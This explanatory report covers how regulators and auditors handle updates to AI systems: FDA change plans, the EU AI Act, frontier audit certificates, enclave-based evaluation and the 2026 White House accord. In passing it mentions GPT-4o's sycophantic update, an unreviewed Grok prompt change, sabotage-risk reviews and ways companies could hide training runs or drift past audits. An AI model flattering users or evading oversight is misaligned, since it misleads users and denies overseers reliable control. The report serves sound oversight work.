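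Test data can also become less useful over time. If a manufacturer tests ten successive updates on the same recordings, its developers may learn which ones are difficult and adjust the model to them. FDA asks how the manufacturer will prevent this. Adding new recordings helps, but the manufacturer must then run the original device on them too for the comparison to be fair.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to plan for

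The monitor has one task, so its manufacturer can list the results that matter and FDA can tell when a new version does something else. In another FDA example, a company's software detects misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays. The company retrains a model on the same images to detect collapsed lungs, with the same sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly leaves unflagged). The company still needs to submit a new application because the plan covers only feeding tubes.

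A general-purpose model has no such boundary. The same retraining could affect its advice about medicines, its computer code and its tone, and each would need its own acceptance criteria. Suppose a good update has a 90 per cent chance of passing any one criterion, and the results are independent. With two criteria, it passes both 81 per cent of the time. With twenty, the chance of passing them all is

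0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The developer could restore the overall chance to 90 per cent by using roughly twice as many test items for each criterion. A fault that no criterion covers is much harder to deal with. GPT-4o's sycophantic update, for example, would have passed under any plan that did not mention sycophancy.

FDA is considering how to regulate medical devices built on generative AI, which produces text or images. In August 2026 it requested comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not change policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these devices accept open-ended inputs and can change through their prompts, document searches and filters as well as their models. MedTech Dive reports that the possible inputs and outputs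 may be too numerous to test, so FDA is considering benchmarks inspired partly by doctors' exams.

A manufacturer could rerun the same benchmarks after each change, possibly under a predetermined plan. But Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that FDA has not explained how to write the design requirements from which acceptance criteria should follow. For the monitor, "detect instability" leads directly to a measure of sensitivity. For a chatbot that answers patients' questions, even a safety criterion is complicated. The chatbot can do harm by missing a heart attack or by sending every patient to the emergency department, so the manufacturer has to set limits for both errors across conversations it cannot list in advance.

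A plan also assumes that the manufacturer decides when the device changes. If the device relies on another company's model, the supplier may update that model before the manufacturer decides to change the device. According to Covington, FDA would hold the manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device, and is asking what contracts or technical controls could help the manufacturer detect such updates. One proposal would let suppliers give FDA confidential information about their models, which could include commitments to give notice of updates, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Submission would be voluntary, however, and in Facchini's study no provider's contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same.

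Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA authorisation, has suggested repeating a performance test every night. This could reveal a supplier's change within a day, but patients would already have used the new version. The manufacturer could restore the old version only if the supplier still offered it. A manufacturer can avoid this problem by running its own stored copy of an open-weight model.

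FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, partly because it would reduce companies' costs before they have any revenue. Lenz points out that FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA had received more than 500 comments on the paper by November 2026, and that their advice differed widely.

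Manufacturers can meanwhile restrict what the general-purpose model does. In December 2025, FDA cleared a device from UpDoc that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes the device as a conversational exterior around a deterministic protocol. With this design, a manufacturer can set exact criteria for the protocol's decisions and separately test whether the language model passes the patient's answers to the protocol correctly.

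## The EU AI Act: records, quality management and substantial modification

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, also lets companies make some planned changes without a new assessment, but it applies to far more than medical devices. Its strictest rules for systems on the market apply to those it calls "high-risk", which fall into two groups. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys. Annex III lists eight areas of use, including hiring, education and law enforcement.

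The "provider", usually the company that develops the system, must carry out a conformity assessment before releasing it, checking it against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. The "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, but many systems now in development will have to meet them.

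### The duty to keep records

| Articles | What the provider must do | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| 11: technical documentation | Describe the system, its development and its tests before release, and keep the description up to date | Whether the live version matches its description, and what has changed since release |
| 12: logs | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life | What the system did in a particular case |
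| 17: quality management | Write down procedures for design, testing, data, modifications and record-keeping | Whether staff followed the company's own procedure for an update |
| 18 and 19: retention | Keep the documentation for ten years and the logs for at least six months | What an earlier version was like and what it did |
| 72: post-market monitoring | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Whether the system still meets the requirements |

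An annex to the Act sets out the minimum content of the technical documentation, including several items that directly concern updates. The provider must state the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones, describe the changes made over its life, and include test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff. The provider must also give the reasons for its main design choices. Such reasons are often missing from even a very open record like Olmo 3's.

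The rule on logs is less specific. Logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must include the time of each use and the database searched. Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim. A hiring tool might log every score but, like the hospital's message-sorting system, omit the model version, and its provider could argue that the log complies.

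Article 17 legally requires providers to have written quality assurance procedures. These must cover tests before, during and after development, including how often to run them, and must set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. An auditor can compare the procedures with the records of a particular update to check whether they were followed. The procedures alone would not show this, as when xAI's prompt review was bypassed.

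The two retention periods are poorly matched. If an applicant complains eight months after a hiring tool rejected them, the provider can produce the description and test reports for that version, but it may have lawfully deleted the log of the applicant's score. The employer must also keep any logs it controls, but only for six months unless another law sets a different period.

The ten-year rule has gaps too. It covers documents but does not mention the model's weights, so a provider could keep a complete description of a version that nobody can run any more. The ten years also start when the system goes on the market. Read literally, the rule would let a provider that changes an online service in its ninth year discard the record of that change a year later, unless the change legally made it a new system. Counting the ten years from the day each version goes out of use would be safer.

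The Act requires post-market monitoring to include, where relevant, the system's interaction with other AI systems. While investigating a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that stores a complete copy of the faulty version can repair the live one sooner without losing evidence of the causes.

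### When a change requires a new assessment

A change to a high-risk system after its release is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it does one of two things:

- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or
- it changes the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The modified system then counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. A customer who makes the change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing.

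Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will remain compliant. This exemption may not cover a system that learns only when its provider retrains it, but the general definition of substantial modification already excludes changes that the provider planned in its assessment.

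### Two changes to a hiring tool

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, discusses a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs at a retailer. Some details of the first change below are invented.

The vendor plans to retrain the tool every three months on the latest twelve months of applications. The initial assessment includes this plan. The tool's inputs and purpose will stay the same, and the vendor will test each new version on the same 2,000 past applications. Each version must shortlist at least 85 per cent of the applicants whom experienced recruiters judged suitable, and its impact ratio for women, the measure used in New York's bias audits, must be at least 0.90.

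| | Limit in the plan | Original | First retraining | Second retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants shortlisted | At least 85% | 88% | 89% | 91% |
| Impact ratio for women | At least 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The first retrained version is within both limits, so the vendor can record the results and release it without a new conformity assessment. The second is better at finding suitable applicants but treats women worse than the plan allows. The vendor can correct the model and test it again. If it wants to release the second version uncorrected, it cannot rely on the plan, and a loss of fairness on this scale probably affects compliance.

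In CERRE's contrasting example, the retailer's staff reconfigure the tool to evaluate employees for promotion. They feed it performance reviews and attendance data, and add a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Promotion is a separate use on the Act's high-risk list, and the vendor never trained or validated the model on this kind of data. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. The retailer would then become the provider and would need to document, test and assess the tool before using it for promotions.

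### Harder cases

CERRE also describes changes that are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its jobs instead of only entry-level ones. Its staff might lower the cut-off for the shortlist in the settings, which could favour one group of applicants even though no code or training data has changed. Or the vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version that is much more or less accurate.

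In each case, much depends on the scope of the initial assessment. A vendor that assessed the tool for every type of job and a range of cut-offs can later change both freely within those limits. Providers therefore have a reason to make the initial assessment broad, but they must then show that the system complies across the whole range.

The Blue Guide, the EU's guidance on product rules, has a rule of thumb that CERRE summarises as follows. A change is substantial if the first risk assessment did not allow for it, or if it makes the product dangerous in a new way or more dangerous than before, so that the product needs new safeguards. For AI, CERRE recommends more detailed guidance that covers changes to the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the organisation. This would include a revised system prompt that unlocks new capabilities, a replaced filter or a change in who oversees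 the system. CERRE also suggests publishing examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as EU regulators have done for medical software.

### When developers must update a Model Report

The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models have no single intended purpose and no initial conformity assessment, so regulators cannot compare a change with an assessed baseline. Developers can instead show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025.

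Under the Code, the developer of a model with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, gives the Commission's AI Office a Model Report. The report describes the model and its evaluations, and explains why the developer considers risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons acceptable. It also lists the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, so an auditor can later check whether any of these conditions has occurred.

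The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computation while the model answers, new uses, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

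Suppose a developer releases a model in January that completes 20 per cent of a set of simulated cyberattacks in tests. The developer argues in its report that this is too little to help a skilled attacker. In March the developer wants to give the model tools for running programs on remote servers. The weights stay the same, but with the tools the model completes 45 per cent. The January argument no longer holds, so the developer has to reassess the risk, and perhaps add safeguards, before users get the tools.

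For its most capable models, the developer must also provide an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed. Each update includes a version number, a date and a list of what changed and why. A separate chapter of the Code covers general documentation about the model and requires developers to keep earlier versions of that documentation for ten years after the model's release. An auditor can therefore reconstruct what the developer knew about the model at different times.

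Someone inside the company must also check this work. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, explains that developers must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Code also requires developers to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

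The Model Report concerns only systemic risks, so the prompt change that made Claude Code worse at programming in April 2026 would probably not have required an update to the report.

### The compute threshold for modifiers

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that further trains an existing general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative threshold, this applies if the additional training uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

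A common estimate of training computation, in arithmetic operations, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For the first training stage of the larger Olmo 3 model, this gives

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴

and a third of that is about 3.5 × 10²³. A company that trains the model further on 100 million tokens of medical text uses only about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one eighteen-thousandth of the threshold. It would need more than 1.8 trillion tokens to cross the line.

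If a modifier does not know how much computation the original developer used, the threshold for becoming a provider is one third of 10²⁵ operations when the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ when it does not. A company that becomes a provider by modifying a general-purpose model without systemic risk has to document only the modification, including any new training data.

The threshold does not apply to developers that update their own models. The Commission treats later training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer's existing duties continue.

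### The rules in force in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
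| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

An auditor who examines a hiring tool in December 2026 therefore cannot yet use the Act to require the logs or documentation described above. Many tools will remain outside the rules even after 2027, because a system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the provider has lawfully sold or supplied one unit by the time the rules apply, later units of the same model are also exempt. The exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities.

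A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore avoid the high-risk duties as long as it makes no significant change to the design. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then put off major changes, including ones that would make the tool fairer. Under the original Act, a "significant change" is the same in substance as a substantial modification. But an exempt tool may never have had a conformity assessment, so it is unclear what its vendor could cite to prove that a change was planned.

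The harmonised standards are also late. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it can presume they meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

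This appears to be the final form of prEN 18286, a draft European standard that went out for public comment in October 2025. The draft turns the list in Article 17 into detailed requirements for a provider's quality-management system. An auditor can use it now as a set of criteria, but a provider should check the Official Journal before relying on it as legal proof of compliance. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers of those models to the Code of Practice, but following the Code does not create the same legal presumption of compliance.

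The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which were still in preparation when CERRE published its recommendations in June 2026. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), from May, cover only which systems are high-risk. Until the Commission settles the harder cases, providers should at least record why they considered each update substantial or not, so that an auditor can examine the reasoning.

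### The cost of compliance

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. A vendor that had to pay the lower amount for every monthly update would spend €286,200 a year on one system.

A new assessment should cost much less in practice, because the Blue Guide does not require companies to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that a change leaves unaffected. With AI, though, it may be hard to tell which aspects are unaffected. The retailer's vendor can reasonably keep its earlier fairness results if it moves a button on the screen, but if it retrains the model, it has to rerun at least some of the tests to know whether those results still hold.

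In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council acknowledge that the burden has been heavier than expected, and attribute this to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They postpone the rules and let small, medium-sized and somewhat larger companies submit technical documentation on a simplified form. They say these measures do not reduce protection, but for auditors that will depend partly on whether the form keeps the version history and signed test reports.

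CERRE adds that an overly broad definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their systems. The series this paper belongs to received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition, although the paper's author, Daniel Schnurr, takes sole responsibility for its content. The concern is still reasonable, since a vendor that finds a bias in its system should not have to wait months for a new assessment before fixing it.

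### Providers that assess themselves

Most providers of Annex III systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The Act prescribes internal assessment for hiring and education systems, although Verma and colleagues describe independent "notified bodies" as evaluating them. Biometric systems are the only Annex III use on the Omnibus's list of what notified bodies can assess.

The vendor of the hiring tool therefore decides whether the tool complies, which future changes to plan for, and whether each update stays within the plan. In the United States, the FDA at least reviews a medical manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can use it. A self-assessment also never expires, whereas a notified body's certificate lasts at most four or five years. A hiring tool might therefore never need a second assessment in the EU, even if it needs a new bias audit every year in New York.

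Professional certifiers had experience mainly with product safety, so the EU's lawmakers limited outside assessment of other AI systems, at least in an initial phase, as they explain in the Act's introductory text. National authorities can still check a provider's work later by demanding its documentation, the data it used for training and testing and, in some circumstances, its source code.

The Omnibus gives the AI Office further powers over most systems whose provider also develops the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can demand access and explanations, order a company to retain data and documents, and appoint independent auditors. A retention order could preserve logs that the company might otherwise delete after six months, if it arrives before they are deleted.

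These powers answer part of the objection, because a provider that knows an authority may read its files has a reason to keep them honestly. But an authority must first select a system for inspection, and delays in setting up national authorities were one reason for postponing the rules. The EU relies on the provider's own checks for updates that nobody inspects.

### Small changes with large effects

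Updates that are each too small to count as substantial can together change a system considerably. CERRE suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic review of whether these updates add up to a substantial modification, though it would weigh this against the extra work for companies. The review would need the original version as a baseline, as under the FDA's plans.

An update to one system can also cause harm through another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and a second to raise an alarm if the patient's condition worsens afterwards. The second system waits longer before raising an alarm for patients the first has rated low-risk. The first vendor recalibrates its system under an approved plan, making its estimates for elderly patients more accurate. But the second vendor tested its system with the old ratings,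 so some patients may now get a later warning. It isn't clear that either vendor has made a substantial modification.

The duty to monitor interactions with other AI systems could reveal this, but only if the vendors learn of each other's updates. CERRE notes that the Act contains few procedures for sharing that information. The hospital is best placed to detect the problem because it has both systems' logs. It could rerun the alarm system's tests whenever the risk estimates change.

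The compute threshold for general-purpose models is even easier to stay below. A company could remove a model's safety training with far less than a third of the original computation, and writing a new system prompt takes no training at all. The Commission calls its threshold indicative and acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would meet it, though it expected more to do so over time. The high-risk rules cover some modifications below the threshold because they depend on how a system is used. They don't cover a chatbot modified for general conversation, but a company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, however little computation it uses.

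## Frontier AI developers: audits that expire when the system changes

The EU leaves most checks on updates to the company that makes them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors with access to confidential records examine developers of the most capable AI, and that an audit's conclusions expire when the company changes what the auditor examined. The proposal covers developers whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best and concentrates on models whose weights are secret.

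Miles Brundage, who also led the 2020 report that compared AI logs with flight recorders, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Some co-authors work for organisations that already assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical difficulties, but their employers would probably gain from more demand for audits.

### Why the audit covers the whole company

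An audit of one model can be correct and still mislead readers about its developer. The auditor may examine a well-controlled chatbot while staff use a more capable model internally with fewer restrictions. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a single chat may help with it when software splits the task into harmless-looking steps. A company can also secure its public API but leave its stored weights exposed, so a thief could run the model without any of the filters.

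Brundage and colleagues describe another such problem, "configuration drift", in which the company changes the prompt, filters, tools or routing around a model but not its weights. The auditor may also have tested a version that never matched the live one.

The proposal therefore has auditors examine a company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. They would check for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms from people's relationship with AI, such as emotional dependence.

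### Three speeds of checking

Some parts of a company change much faster than others. It would waste time to interview the managers again after every new prompt, and an annual interview would miss most of the prompts. Brundage and colleagues match the frequency of checking to the speed of change:

| What changes | Examples | How auditors check it |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Governance, safety culture, release procedures, security | A thorough review once or twice a year |
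| From time to time | Training runs, releases, further training, serious incidents | A review triggered by each event |
| Constantly | Live behaviour, settings, patterns of use | Automated monitoring that logs changes and raises alerts |

Even a part that seldom changes may need frequent checks if a fault in it could do great harm. A lead auditor combines the results and coordinates any specialists.

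The failures of 2025 suggest that a company needs all three. A yearly review would probably have missed the unannounced change to Grok's prompt in May, and no event would have triggered an extra review. Software that logged every change to the live prompt could have raised an alert that night. Monitoring might have shown little wrong with OpenAI's sycophantic update at first, because users liked the answers. An auditor reviewing the release could have read the testers' doubts and asked why the company had overruled them.

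Practice was far from this when the proposal appeared. Outside assessors typically examined a system once, and companies often updated it without giving them access to examine it again.

### A certificate and three updates

Under the proposal, a certificate lists the facts the auditor's conclusion depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the deployment route (how the model reaches its users). It also defines which changes count as material. When one occurs, the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate until someone has reviewed the change. A simpler version gives every certificate an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public website where customers could look up each company's auditor and latest results.

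Aviation has a similar rule. An organisation must apply to amend its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. But AI companies may update their systems far more often, and the effects of these updates can be subtle or appear gradually.

In this invented example, an auditor gives an AI assistant 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons. The assistant provides useful help with 14 of them, so it withstands 98.6 per cent. On 1 March the auditor certifies that the assistant withstands at least 98 per cent, under these conditions:

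| Condition | Value on 1 March |
|---|---|
| Model version | 4.0, identified by a hash of its weights |
| Safety configuration | A filter that blocks requests with a risk score of 0.50 or more |
| Deployment route | The company's own app |

On 20 March the company releases version 4.1, which it has trained further on computer code. The hash no longer matches, so the auditor flags the certificate and repeats the test. The new version helps with 14 requests, as before, and the auditor extends the certificate to it.

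In April the company starts selling the same model through a cloud provider that uses its own filter. Users of the company's app still get the system the auditor tested, so the certificate remains valid for them. It doesn't cover the cloud provider's customers, but they may see the model's name on it and assume that it does.

In May, users complain that the filter blocks harmless biology questions, and the company raises the threshold to 0.55. The assistant now helps with 19 of the 1,000 dangerous requests, up from 14. The share it withstands has fallen only from 98.6 to 98.1 per cent, still above the certified minimum, but the number that succeed has risen by 36 per cent. Auditors could reasonably disagree about whether to withdraw the certificate.

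Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Financial auditors have thresholds for deciding what is material, but there is no consensus on how large a change in an AI system should require a new certificate. The auditor in the example could settle the matter by stating on the certificate how change is measured and how much is allowed. But if every company negotiates its own definition, two certificates that look alike may offer very different protection, and companies have a reason to choose the auditor with the most lenient definition.

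The example certificate also has no condition for the system prompt. It would stay valid after a new instruction like the length limit Anthropic gave Claude Code, even if the instruction changed the assistant's refusals. If the auditor made every setting a condition, the certificate would lapse almost every day, and the proposal warns auditors against overreacting to changes. One compromise would be to hash the complete configuration, have software repeat the 1,000 requests whenever the hash changes, and call in the auditor only if the result falls outside the certificate's limit. This would work for claims that software can test, but not for claims about how managers make decisions.

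### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit also needs to know how hard the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust:

| Level | Access and records | What auditors could detect | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with and without filters; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents; written statements from the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Now |
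| AAL-2, several months or more | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; interviews in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; staff not following policy in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, several years | Full access to all models, training data and detailed logs; internal messages about safety; extensive continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Perhaps early 2027, with investment |
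| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the infrastructure; checks of the hardware itself; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Perhaps late 2027, with investment |

AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-4 is meant for situations where nobody can rely on trust, such as a US-China agreement on AI safety.

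Only AAL-1 was feasible at the time. In one of the first examples, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. The mid-2026 estimate for AAL-2 depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets, so reaching that date does not by itself make such audits possible.

Certificates that downgrade automatically are one method for AAL-3, a level that Brundage and colleagues considered very difficult to reach at best. An AAL-2 auditor checks that the company has deployed the model the auditor examined, but does only limited monitoring. Until AAL-3 becomes practical, a certificate will probably lapse only when it reaches its expiry date or when the company reports changing the system.

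Repeating a limited audit is a poor substitute for continuous access. The proposal's rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4. A company that ordered a new AAL-1 audit for each monthly release would spend $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year, in the same range as the cost of continuous access. Each audit would also take several weeks, so the next version might come out before the auditor had finished.

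### Finding what the company leaves out

The two highest levels require evidence that the records are complete. The same problem arises when an AI agent keeps its own log. One partial solution is compute accounting, in which auditors compare the amount of computation a company reports with the amount its chips could have done.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips. In a 30-day month they can provide

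10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours

and the company's records account for 6.9 million. The auditor doesn't know what happened in the other 300,000, but can limit the possibilities. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, or 1.4 million chip-hours. On similar chips, the company could not have hidden a training run of that size in that month, although it could have hidden one about a fifth as large. The calculation depends on an accurate count of the chips, which should come from someone other than the people who write the training records.

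Compute accounting cannot detect every important change, because switching off a safety filter or copying a model's weights to a USB stick takes almost no computation. For these cases, Brundage and colleagues suggest rewarding employees who report what the company has hidden. They also describe devices that would send a small, agreed amount of information out of a data centre but let no commands in, so that auditors could tell whether the chips were still running the audited model.

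### AVERI's test of a Gemini model

Even a simple test of a model can require one side to trust the other. Google DeepMind (2026) explains that either the evaluators had to give the developer their test questions, which it might see in advance, or the developer had to give the evaluators the model's weights, which they might leak.

In 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without either side having to do this. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then did the same. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and the Singapore institute used its own. The model ran in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator should be unable to read. OpenMined's PySyft software managed the process. In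 outline, an evaluation of this kind works as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator both approve the program that will run the test.
2. The hardware measures the software in the enclave and signs the result, so both sides can check that it is the program they approved.
3. The developer supplies the weights and the evaluator supplies the prompts, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
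4. The model answers the prompts inside the enclave, and the developer sees neither the prompts nor the answers.

The pilot mainly showed that this method works on a commercial model. Neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the evaluators' prompts or the model's responses. Earlier trials of PySyft with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used only small systems that were not in production. Flash-Lite is one of the lighter models of its generation, so the pilot does not show how well the method would work with the largest ones.

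The evaluators still had to trust the enclave technology. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so only their protections kept Google, the company being tested, from seeing the prompts. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that such proofs depend on trust in the company that designs and makes the hardware.

Secret prompts are particularly useful for a system that keeps changing, because AVERI could put the same questions to the next version and compare the results with less risk that Google had tuned the model to them. But a single evaluation covers only the weights that were in the enclave that day. Customers may receive the model with a different system prompt and filters, or a newer version. To keep the result current, AVERI would have to repeat the test at each release and establish that the live service used the weights it had tested.

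Anthropic has publicly committed to prototyping that last step, which would sign each output to link it to a particular set of weights. A customer could then check whether an answer came from the model the auditor tested. The signature would not cover the prompt or the filters unless Anthropic added them. An enclave test also leaves out the company's decisions, so even with signed outputs it would be only one part of an AAL-2 audit.

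### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety agreement with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that it leaves room for later federal legislation.

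The accord contained no deadlines. On 3 December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
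| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Put minimum internal standards for those controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the one about the board is especially weak because the companies only "aim" to hold the meeting. According to the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This risk is serious but much narrower than the four kinds in Brundage's proposal.

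Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 30 December and meet its commitment before the auditor had examined anything. The auditor might also start work a month before the company has the minimum standards that an audit could measure it against. None of the five commitments mentions updates or says when an auditor should look again.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who can do them. The objection is still strong, because two companies could fulfil the same promise with audits of very different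 quality.

The companies can fill many of these gaps themselves. Each could have its auditor's contract specify the assurance level, the conditions on which the conclusions depend and the events that require a new check. Desai mentions a recent offering for AI agents that combines SOC 2, an established type of examination of a company's controls, with technical tests repeated every quarter. Quarterly tests would improve on a single audit, but Google redirected one of the models in Facchini's study to its successor after 24 days.

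### State laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both regulate frontier developers. As enacted in September 2025, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they use outside assessors. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to hire an auditor.

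Brundage and colleagues checked how well the two laws cover their four kinds of risk. The laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out harms such as emotional dependence. An auditor who checked only for compliance with these laws would have little reason to look for the kind of sycophancy that OpenAI missed in GPT-4o.

Existing rules tend to require a company to have a safety policy but specify little about its contents. An audit under such rules mainly checks the company against its own promises, which it can rewrite. The proposal suggests that lawmakers could add an audit requirement to existing transparency rules, using the same thresholds to determine which companies are covered. Governments could also start by requiring audits of the AI they buy for health care and defence.

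### Who would do the audits, and who would pay

There may be too few people able to do this work. A full audit needs experts in AI evaluation, security and governance, and sometimes in biology or nuclear weapons. Many AI experts also own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the audited company, but let other specialists take part if they disclose their shares. They also want large accounting firms to work with small specialist firms, and academics to train as part-time auditors.

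Small firms may still refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear that a company will sue them over a bad result. The proposal would give auditors limited legal protection if they follow good practice. These measures could increase the supply of auditors, but expiring certificates would also increase demand, perhaps several times over. Auditors would have to automate many of the repeat checks.

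Payment is harder to solve. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. If a firm worked only for the accord's six signatories and they all paid it the same amount, each would provide about 17 per cent. The firm could take on other clients, but there are few frontier developers, and Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

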